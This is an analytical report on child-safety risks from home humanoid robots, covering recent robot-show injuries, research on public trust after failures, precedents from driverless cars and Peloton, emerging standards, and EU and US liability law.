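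Accounts differ on what controlled the robot. The parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as displays of programmed moves. Both could be right, since an operator may start a routine that the robot then carries out. The AI Incident Database does not settle the cause. Learned software may have kept the robot balanced, but a person or a script probably chose the kick, so the accident is little evidence of how a robot with a learned policy would behave around a toddler while tidying a room.

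TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy's parents went to the police and that critics faulted the venue for not apologising. His mother also complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

In March, a dancing humanoid had hit a child in the face with its arm. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places the accident in a shopping mall and calls it a malfunction because the robot did not detect the child and carried on dancing. This does not establish a malfunction, since a robot that plays a fixed routine without detecting people will carry on after hitting someone even if nothing is broken. Video shows the robot veering towards the crowd, according to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally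 Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*, so it may also have drifted out of position. Lim identifies it as another G1 but puts the accident at a festival in Shanxi, a different province with a similar name. None of the three sources describes the injury in detail.

A much worse injury did not draw wide attention until nine months after it happened. In November 2025, a kindergarten class was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei, when a robot under staff control stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four baby teeth, needed stitches in her lip and has had five laser treatments for the scar, as 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The operator's employer confirmed to 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was a Unitree (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026).

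The girl's family asked for 150,000 yuan, and the company offered 20,000 on top of medical costs, calling it humanitarian aid. The dispute reached the national press in late August 2026. By September 2 the museum said the parents had settled, according to 第一财经's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). The boy in Xinjiang had a far milder injury, but footage of his accident spread around the world within days.

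A faster operator could hardly have prevented these blows, because a kick lands before a person can react and stop a G1. Some robots cannot stop in the middle of a routine. In March, a performing robot's leg hit a boy in Linyi who had crossed a safety line. The rental company told reporters that the robot could not stop a move once it had received the command.

Distance is the main protection at a show, and venues provide it unevenly. 北京日报's *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (2026) reports fixed fences at some venues, tape at others and, at a few, only staff asking people to stand back. It also includes an interview with a mother who shielded her four-year-old daughter when a dancing robot at a mall in Hunan walked towards the audience and toppled over. The girl was unhurt, but the robot cut her mother's nose, and doctors expect a scar.

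The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow in July 2022 was an industrial arm that used programmed motions to carry out moves chosen by chess software. The seven-year-old reached for a piece before the arm had finished its turn, and it pinned his finger to the board until adults pulled him free. The arm evidently had no working way to distinguish a finger from a chess piece, or to let go. An official of the Russian Chess Federation said the boy had broken the safety rules by moving too soon, which is a weak defence of a machine that plays against children. The boy went on playing in the tournament with his finger in a cast.

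The Knightscope K5 had the most in common with a home robot of these machines because it steered itself. In July 2016, this 300-pound (136 kg) security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy while patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said it knocked him down and drove over his foot, and Fortune's *robot runs over young boy* (2016) used their version in its headline. Knightscope said the robot swerved to avoid him and he ran backwards into it. He had a swollen foot and a scrape. The company apologised, and the centre took the robots off patrol. Even if Knightscope's account is correct, the robot failed to allow for something toddlers often do.

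### Why one error can outweigh a good record

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, including forecasts of how well business students had done on their course. People who had seen the model's forecasts and errors were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing a person make larger errors did much less to put people off human forecasts.

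Participants in those experiments had only a small bonus at stake, and they saw a series of errors. A parent may see a single error, in a news report about a robot that injured a child. The effect could be much stronger in that case, but nobody has measured it.

The kind of error also affects trust. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for letters on a screen with help from an automatic detector. Participants trusted and relied on the detector less when it missed easy letters than when it missed difficult ones. Families will probably find it much harder to forgive a robot for setting a hot pan on an occupied play mat, which hardly any parent would do, than for spilling tea when a running child bumps it, which many parents have done. They have some reason to, because the error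 with the pan suggests that the robot doesn't understand what it is looking at and may make other strange errors.

People also tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) found this in *How Humans Judge Machines* by describing the same events to different groups, with either a person or a machine as the cause. People may therefore blame a robot that accidentally scalds a child more than a father who does the same, because they give the father credit for meaning well.

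Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that when a driver and a partly automated car share control and both make mistakes, the driver gets more of the blame (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*). If this also holds for home robots, a company whose robots have remote operators may find it easy to blame an accident on an operator, as the museum in Xiangyang did, or on a parent who had left the room. This could protect the robot's reputation without fixing the fault.

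People generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's, which may be the most worrying result for an industry. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied mistakes in government services and found that an algorithm's failure lowered people's expectations of other algorithms more than an official's failure lowered their expectations of other officials. The Xinjiang kick had a similar effect on at least one technology writer. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) called for keeping robots, including early home robots, away from people until the robots are 100% safe. Testing cannot prove that a robot is 100% safe, and a kick from a show robot is weak evidence about NEO.

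Some of this generalising is sensible. A careless driver is one driver, whereas every robot running the same policy may share the same fault. How far one accident should lower confidence depends on how many hours the robots have already worked. In the earlier safety-case example, the maker starts out 90% confident that the rate is one serious injury per 10 million child-exposed hours and not one per million. If a single serious injury occurs in the first 1.1 million hours, the confidence becomes

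$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.11\,e^{-0.11}}{0.9 \times 0.11\,e^{-0.11} + 0.1 \times 1.1\,e^{-1.1}} \approx 0.71$$

If an injury occurs within the first 100,000 hours, confidence that the robot has the lower injury rate falls to about 50%. One injury in 10 million hours would raise that confidence to more than 99.9%, because a robot with the higher rate would probably have injured about ten children by then. An early accident should therefore count for much more than a late one, and a parent who stops using a new robot after its first serious accident is not necessarily overreacting.

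### Can a robot win trust back?

An apology helps restore trust in a robot, at least after a harmless failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks or counted the ones left in storage. Trust fell sharply when the robot failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance, which recovered 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. If trust had dropped from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale, a 44% recovery would bring it back to about 63.

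Most of that recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is reasonable, because an apology shows good manners but doesn't fix anything. A missing foam brick is also much less serious than a scalded child. After a real injury, a sad face on the robot might well make the parents angrier.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a simulated robot that made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises each failed to restore trust fully.

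People can also trust a robot too soon. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire alarm, with smoke, after a robot had guided people to a meeting room. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. A tired parent who needs the dishes done may similarly keep using a robot that has had a near miss. Lost trust is therefore not always a problem to solve, because a family is safer without a dangerous robot.

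Giving people some control over the robot may restore acceptance better than an apology. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that only 32% of participants chose an imperfect model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly. A family might get similar control from a setting that keeps the robot from handling hot drinks or stops it whenever a child is in the room, which could also prevent another injury.

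### Driverless cars after Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the closest test of how one accident affects a whole industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The motoring organisation AAA found soon afterwards that 73% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. Uber suspended its tests, resumed them on a small scale and sold its self-driving business in 2020, while its competitors carried on.

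Two later accidents had very different consequences:

| | Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. It struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) | A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child |
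| Injury | Severe | Minor: the child stood up and walked to the pavement |
| Earlier record | A crash with a fire engine that August, after which Cruise halved its fleet at the state's request | 127 million driverless miles with, by Waymo's analysis, about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but also illegal passes of stopped school buses |
| Disclosure | California's regulator said that Cruise left out the dragging | Waymo contacted the federal regulator the same day and published its account within a week |
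| What followed | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise halted its US fleet, and its chief executive resigned | Federal agencies opened investigations, and Waymo kept operating |

Cruise's failure to disclose what happened probably did the most to turn its accident into a crisis. Another driver had caused the first impact, and Cruise might have survived if it had been honest about what its car did next. Its staff played a video for officials without pointing out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the playback. The regulator suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, citing the danger and the missing information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, although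 it also cited the cost and growing competition.

Severity matters as well. The child in Santa Monica walked away, and prompt disclosure probably would not have kept Waymo's cars on the road as easily if the child had died. Waymo could also compare its car favourably with a human driver. It used a model to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy. The estimate is Waymo's own, and it does not consider whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which is one of the things federal investigators set out to examine.

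Waymo's long record helped, as the calculation above would predict, because one minor injury after 127 million miles is weak evidence that its cars are dangerous. But the record was less reassuring about children, since Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin. If a home robot had an accident with a toddler, its maker's record of millions of hours in childless homes would also be less reassuring about children.

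Two cases are not enough to separate the effects of severity, disclosure and record, because Cruise did worse on all three. They do show that a company can fail without its competitors failing too. Waymo kept driving in San Francisco throughout Cruise's crisis and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. AAA's surveys also found no jump in fear of self-driving cars, with 68% of drivers afraid in early 2023, before the Cruise accident, and 66% in early 2024.

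Disclosure will be harder for a home-robot company because its cameras film the inside of a family's home, possibly with an injured child in view, rather than a public street as a car's do. The parents may not want anyone to see the recording, and the company could use their privacy as an excuse to withhold it. Giving the full logs to an independent investigator would avoid most of this problem. Staff could also expose a cover-up. Figure's former head of product safety has already accused that company, in a lawsuit, of ignoring his warnings.

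### Peloton's treadmill

Peloton's Tread+ was a large home treadmill whose belt could pull a child, a pet or a ball under the back of the machine. In March 2021 Peloton's chief executive announced that a child had died in an accident with one. A month later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told families with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading.

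Peloton gave in on May 5 and recalled about 125,000 treadmills, with full refunds. By then it had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects going under the belt, including 29 of injured children and one of a six-year-old's death. That is one reported child injury for every 4,300 machines. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots would have injured two or three children. The chief executive apologised for having resisted, and Peloton's shares fell by about 15% that day. In 2023 the company agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, mainly because it had not reported the danger promptly. It began selling the Tread+ again later that year, with a guard at the back.

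Other companies kept selling treadmills throughout. This suggests that regulators and buyers can blame a danger to children in the home on one product rather than on every product of its kind. But treadmills were familiar, and Peloton could fix its model with a visible piece of hardware. If a robot running a learned policy injured a child, its maker might have only a new version of the policy and some test results to show worried parents.

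### Could one serious injury halt home robots?

An accident of this kind is likely eventually, even if the robots are as safe as their makers promise. A fleet of 100,000 robots that exactly met the illustrative target would accumulate about 11 million child-exposed hours a year, with a two-in-three chance of seriously injuring at least one child in that time.

One such injury could plausibly stop the whole industry. Families can live without a household robot, so they can easily refuse one. Only a few companies make them, none has a long record with small children, and many buyers would not know whether another company's robot shares the fault. A single child's death has helped to end a product before. In 1987 a lawn dart, a heavy metal-tipped garden toy, killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California. Her father campaigned for a ban, and the United States outlawed lawn darts the following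 year. However, lawn darts had already sent thousands of people to emergency rooms, and few people depended on them.

The Chinese shows are evidence on the other side. Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on August 19, 2026, eleven weeks after the kick in Xinjiang, as Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports. During the October holiday, after the Xiangyang injury had become national news, one rental platform put nearly a thousand robots into almost 200 shows, and families with children made up more than 80% of the audience. Worldwide shipments of humanoids rose 45% in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth.

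Officials in Beijing chose to supervise robot shows rather than ban them. In August, a development zone in the city gave trial permits to three companies, including one that uses a version of the G1. 新京报's *首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地* (2026) reports 14 safety officers for the first seven robots, along with electronic fences and 16 cameras. The companies must also report every show in advance, according to 人民日报's *具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”* (2026). The shows have two safety officers per robot, and no family could provide that many trained adults to supervise a laundry robot.

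This is weaker evidence about homes than it appears. A visit to a robot show lasts a few minutes, and parents can hold their child's hand. None of the reported accidents killed anyone. People who rent robots for a shopping mall also want to attract a crowd, whereas parents would be deciding whether to leave a robot in the kitchen with a toddler every evening.

One serious injury would probably stop the company responsible, at least for some weeks, and make many families keep other companies' robots away from their children. Adults living without children would be unlikely to stop using home robots, since they would have much less reason to give them up. The danger to the industry would be much greater if a child died on video, if the company had hidden earlier warnings, or if a second company's robot did the same thing soon afterwards. A company that had sold only to childless homes could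 keep most of its robots running during the investigation, while one that had advertised to busy parents from the start might have to switch off nearly all of its robots at once.

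## Standards, law and liability

In the United States and the European Union, a company can sell a humanoid robot to a family with a baby before any official has tested it. The law applies mostly after the sale, through recalls and claims for damages. Before the sale, the most detailed guidance comes from technical standards written by committees of engineers, companies and public bodies. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but a company that ignored one may have to explain why in court.

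None of the existing standards fits a home humanoid well. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Several new ones are on the way:

| Standard | Would it cover a humanoid at home? | Latest known stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014, personal care robots | Yes | Published, due for replacement | Voluntary |
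| ISO 13482, revised | Yes | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, possibly published since | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | No, only industrial sites | Committee draft in June 2026 | Voluntary |
| IEC 63682, household robots | Yes, indoors | Draft for vote, German comments closed in July 2026 | Voluntary |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Yes | Approved, in force from April 1, 2027 | Recommended |
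| Nine more Chinese standards | Probably | Proposed, comments open until December 9, 2026 | Would be mandatory |

### ISO 13482 and its revision

The international standards body ISO published *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* in 2014. It covers "mobile servant robots", among others, and users of any age or capability, so toddlers are within its scope. But ISO warned that no complete, internationally recognised pain or injury limits existed for impacts, and there are still none for small children.

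ISO put a draft of the revision to a vote in August 2024 as *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). For most hazards, it requires the maker to design out the danger where possible, then add safeguards, then warn users, and finally check that the measures work. This order suits homes with toddlers, who cannot read warnings. The draft also covers instability while carrying loads or after a collision, autonomous decisions, and moving a robot in an emergency, which a parent would need to do if its arm had trapped a child's finger.

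The maker also has to work out how reliable each safety function must be. This depends on how severe the injury could be, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. A baby on a play mat can't get away from a slow robot arm as an adult usually can, so a maker that considered only adults could choose too weak a safeguard.

The draft mentions children in a footnote to its list of supporting standards. One of those standards contains the formula for how far away a sensor must detect someone, which uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The footnote requires makers who use such figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". The warning is sensible because a five-year-old can easily run faster than 1.6 m/s, but it leaves each company to find its own figure.

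IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (May 2026) is an interview with a critic of the revision, Jae-Seong Lee of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. According to its introduction, the revision sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms that might deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. Lee's main point is that a robot changes what people do, which then changes what the robot does. For example, a toddler may learn that the robot stops whenever someone runs at it and make a game of this. Each stop may be safe, but the game brings the child close to the robot dozens of times a day.

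Lee also asks whose way of moving the committee treats as normal, and argues that the people most affected, especially older adults, are not systematically represented in the working groups. Toddlers can't sit on a committee, so paediatricians or child-injury researchers would have to represent them.

On test methods, Lee claims only that no binding tests exist for hazards that arise from the interaction itself. It would be unfair to extend this complaint to the whole draft, because most of its hazards come with a part on verification and validation, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The complaint about limits is stronger. The draft defines a hazardous force as one that creates "an unacceptable risk", and defines a hazardous speed in the same way. A maker can therefore pass its own test by setting a generous limit, unless an outsider checks the limit too.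 Enforcement takes a regulator or a court, so no voluntary standard can provide it.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The testing company Intertek has since advertised a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on what it calls "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the revision may already be published.

### Standards for balancing robots and appliances

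ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that may fall when they lose power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a remote operator's control. For household robots, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Progress has been slow. The comment period for a working draft closed in June 2025, according to ISO, and a committee draft followed a year later.

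According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, no current standard fully addresses the risks of active balancing. In North America, TR R15.108 gives companies guidance on analysing the hazards of legged robots. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes it as a stopgap until the ISO standard is ready. Robot Today also notes that a fall can damage the robot's lithium battery and start a fire, a danger that padding would not remove.

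IEC 63682, a draft standard for household robots, comes from the committee that writes safety standards for household appliances. BSI released the British draft, *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), to the public in January, and Germany followed in May. The German edition, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers foreseeable hazards "encountered by all persons", which should include crawling babies. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, excluded robot vacuums, which have a separate standard.

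The general standard for household appliances has similar wording about "all persons", but makes an exception for children playing with the appliance. The exception is fairly reasonable for a kettle, which parents can put out of reach, but a robot moves around the home by itself, and a toddler will almost certainly try to play with it. If IEC 63682 includes the same exception, it will leave out one of the most common ways small children will interact with a robot.

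### China's standards

China has moved fastest on rules specifically for humanoids. In February 2026 the government presented a six-part framework, one part of which covers uses including household service. The framework grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and the grade is the same wherever the robot is used. Robot Today contrasts this with North American industrial rules, which assess the robot, its task and its workplace together. The North American approach would suit families better than a single grade, because the same robot may be safe when it folds towels and dangerous when it carries tea.

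The first six national standards followed in October. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) identifies the announcement as No. 43. Five of the standards set technical requirements for areas such as perception and decision-making, and one covers simulated testing, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended standards. They mostly concern what a robot can do, so a robot could meet them and still be dangerous near a child.

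China's next nine standards for humanoid robots would be mandatory. On December 2, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice from the industry ministry, invited comments on plans to write them. Xinhua reports that they include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. It also lists child care among the settings that humanoids are rapidly entering. Under the ethics standard, each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, and intimate physical contact would need the user's active confirmation, which a two-year-old can't meaningfully give. The mechanical standard will probably matter most for preventing injuries, but the ministry is still deciding whether to start the project, so binding limits on force or speed won't come soon.

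### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, lets makers of most machines certify their own products. But an independent body must assess a machine if it uses a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, meaning one whose failure would put people at greater risk.

If a learned policy folds the laundry while a conventional program limits the arm's speed near people, the policy needs no outside assessment, because safety doesn't depend on it. A neural network that detects a child and makes the robot slow down does perform a safety function. It is less clear whether that network counts as self-evolving if it learned everything at the factory and never changes in the home. If it doesn't count, the manufacturer could certify its own child detector, including each retrained version.

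The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. These limits are easy to specify for a factory robot that loads metal parts. People buy a general-purpose home robot because they can ask it for almost anything, so its maker will want to define the task very broadly, but a definition such as "household chores" would be too broad to protect anyone.

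There is also some doubt about whether the regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A maker could argue that a robot that washes dishes is a household appliance. The radio rules require products to be safe, but they take their mechanical safety aim from the low-voltage rules. Those call for protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience", and people have little experience with home humanoids so far. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expected the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

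The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills some of the gaps for consumer products. It requires safety assessments to consider children's vulnerability and a product's ability to learn. Manufacturers must report, without undue delay, deaths and serious injuries caused by their products.

The EU's AI Act may add requirements for training data and human oversight for some robots, but Robot Today notes that the Act sets no limits on a motor's strength or on where a robot may fall.

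### American law and the duty to report

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has no mandatory standard for home robots. Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under need independent testing before sale if a children's safety rule applies to them. A humanoid designed for housework is not a children's product, so it does not need this testing even if it is used around toddlers.

Companies have a strict duty to report hazards, though. A manufacturer, importer or shop must tell the commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. If the company is unsure whether it must report, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate. Peloton's penalty, which was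 mainly for late reporting, shows that the duty is enforced.

This rule could require reports earlier for home robots than for treadmills because the robots record what they do. If the logs show an arm swinging past a child's face at high speed in 40 homes, the company has information that may require a report before anyone is injured. The duty could also discourage companies from analysing their logs for near misses, since a company that never did so would have less to report. The commission can treat a company as knowing what it would have known with reasonable care, but this is harder to prove when nobody kept the data.

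The commission can order a company to stop selling a dangerous product, warn customers, and repair, replace or refund it, usually after a formal hearing, but it negotiates nearly all recalls. A robot maker could disable every robot overnight, which no treadmill company could do with older machines. Repairs are harder to judge because retraining can make a robot's control policy worse, so families should not get the robots back until the company has tested the new version around child dummies.

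### An injury after an update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985. Under both, manufacturers are liable for injuries their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless, but only the new directive explicitly counts software as a product.

Suppose a company sells a robot to a family in Lyon in January 2027. In May the company installs a new control policy, and in June the robot swings a saucepan into a three-year-old's head. Under the 1985 rules, the company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the robot. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect came from an update under the company's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

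The company could not avoid liability by blaming the robot's learning either. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. If the policy came from another company, as Physical Intelligence's policies do, the family could pursue both companies for the full amount. If the owner had installed an unofficial policy that substantially changed the robot, whoever made that change could be liable as the robot's manufacturer.

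The parents still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, while the company holds the logs. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the parents show that a defect is likely.

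The most useful evidence would come from running the old and new policies in a simulator, starting from the same recorded moment. If the old policy stopped in time in 97 of 100 runs and the new one in only 60, the update would be the most likely cause. This test is possible only if the company has kept the old policy and the sensor recordings.

In many EU countries, the company's only remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak if a test with a child dummy would have revealed the defect.

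In the United States, these claims fall under state law. Most states allow claims over defective products, but a family that blames the robot's design often has to show that a safer, practical design was available. An earlier version of the robot's policy could count as that design if it was safer. If no earlier version was safe, the parents might argue that the robot should have had a safety filter, or a soft surface instead of a hard one. They could demand the robot's logs once a lawsuit was under way, but they generally wouldn't benefit from the presumptions in EU law, and an expert who can interpret a robot policy would be expensive.

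### An injury under a remote operator

If an operator carelessly steers the robot's hand into a child, the operator's employer normally has to pay, in both Europe and the United States. The claim is more complicated when a contractor is involved, especially one in another country, but the family may still be able to argue that the robot company chose, trained or supervised the contractor badly. A parent who was steering the robot through the owner's app could be personally at fault.

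Carelessness by an operator is different from a defect in the robot, and the family would normally have to prove the carelessness. Often both will contribute to an injury. Suppose the policy starts to move a hot pan towards a child and alerts an operator one second later. The operator takes control after another second, about as fast as the connection and human reactions allow, and the pan hits the child 0.1 seconds after that. The log will show that a person was in control at impact, but 0.1 seconds is too short to stop a moving arm, so the operator could not have prevented the injury. The policy's movement and the late alert caused it, and both suggest a defect in the robot.

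Tau's operators switch between steering their robots and letting them work alone, so a log that shows only the last controller would be misleading. A usable log needs the time of every handover, what the operator could see, the connection delay, and the movement the policy proposed before the handover.

Under the new EU directive, a company whose defective robot hurts a child owes the same compensation even if an outside contractor's mistake contributed to the injury. In principle the same applies to a parent's mistake, although national law may treat a parent's fault as the child's own. In many American states, a jury can assign part of the blame to a parent who left the room, which may reduce what the company pays.

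A successful claim is worth little if the company cannot pay it, and a child with a serious brain injury may need care for 60 years. Several companies selling home robots are startups, and the EU directive does not require them to carry insurance.

### The Figure lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also claims that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door (Particle.news, *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*). He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

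The claim about investors may matter more to families. Gruendel alleges that he presented a safety plan to two potential investors and that Figure changed the plan after they invested, MEXC reports. He also says Figure dismissed him days after he made his most fully documented complaints. Figure denies the allegations and said it dismissed him for poor performance. These accounts date from soon after the filing and describe no court ruling, so they don't establish whether he is right.

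A gash in a refrigerator door, if it happened, would be alarming, but it cannot be used to estimate reliably what the same movement would do to a child's head. Figure could answer much of the allegation by publishing its impact tests, including the speeds and the parts of the robot that made contact. The case could eventually make test records public, but many lawsuits settle first, and a court can keep commercial documents secret.

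The public should not have to rely on a dismissed employee to learn of such tests. Since 2021, American regulators have required makers of driverless cars to report crashes, and they publish the reports with some details removed, but there is no equivalent for home robots. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to give a company 15 days to comment before releasing information that identifies its product. It also keeps most of the hazard reports that companies submit confidential until it takes action such as a recall. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for a year, but only to show to the authorities on request.

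Parents can report an injury on SaferProducts.gov, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's public database, and the manufacturer can add a reply. These reports may reveal a pattern of injuries before the manufacturer acknowledges it. But they don't include how many hours the robots have worked near children, so ten reports could mean that a robot is dangerous or just that many families use it.

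## When robots may work around small children

People who forecast household robots often give one date for four events: the first sales to households, useful chores without remote human help, ordinary work with a small child in the room, and childcare. These events could easily be ten years or more apart.

| Event | Where things stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First sales to households | Reached: companies have taken orders since late 2025, although few robots have arrived |
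| Useful chores without a remote human | Reached for laundry folding in one 20-home trial, but not for a range of chores |
| Ordinary work with a small child in the room | Not reached |
| Childcare | Not reached |

A robot's work around a small child counts as ordinary here if the maker allows it, no adult has to supervise, and many families who own the robot use it that way. If a father ignores the manual and lets a robot carry laundry past his toddler, that use doesn't count.

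Companies can also say that a robot works "without a remote human" when it still relies on remote help. Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) gives an example from driverless taxis. Waymo's cars usually treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes requests a person's confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Home robots could have the same problem every evening, when thousands of families want the dinner table cleared at the same time. A company should therefore count its robot's requests for help, as well as the minutes of remote control, before it says that the robot works alone.

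Childcare is much harder than housework near a child because the robot would have to act when something goes wrong. A robot babysitter would have to dislodge a grape if a toddler were choking on it, and it would also have to lift a struggling child. NEO's listed carrying capacity is twice a toddler's weight, so strength isn't the main obstacle. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post, Brooks finds no robot that can reliably do even one comparable job for an elderly person, such as helping them out of bed. None of the forecasts below is about childcare.

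### Company targets and what became of them

1X's record is hard to judge because its targets describe different things. After its 2024 plan for a few research homes, it sought people in 2025 to live with a newer version, NEO Gamma, mainly to gather data, according to Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*. That March, its chief executive told TechCrunch that the robot would be in at least a few hundred homes by the end of the year. By October, 1X was taking deposits for deliveries in 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected the first American deliveries at the end of 2026, with remote operators doing some of the work. 1X can still meet that date, but doing so would only meet a sales target.

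In early 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, moved the company's planned tests of its robots in homes from 2027 to 2025, The Decoder reported. EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* quotes him as saying that the company's AI was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated". New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025) described the planned tests as alpha testing, the earliest stage of product testing. Figure published results from 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, after the new date but before the old one.

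In those tests, the robots completed 237 of 420 trials in homes Figure had rented for the purpose, as Adcock (2026) posted at the time. The results are useful evidence of how the robots work around unfamiliar rooms and furniture, but they give very little evidence of how the robots would work in homes with a family in them.

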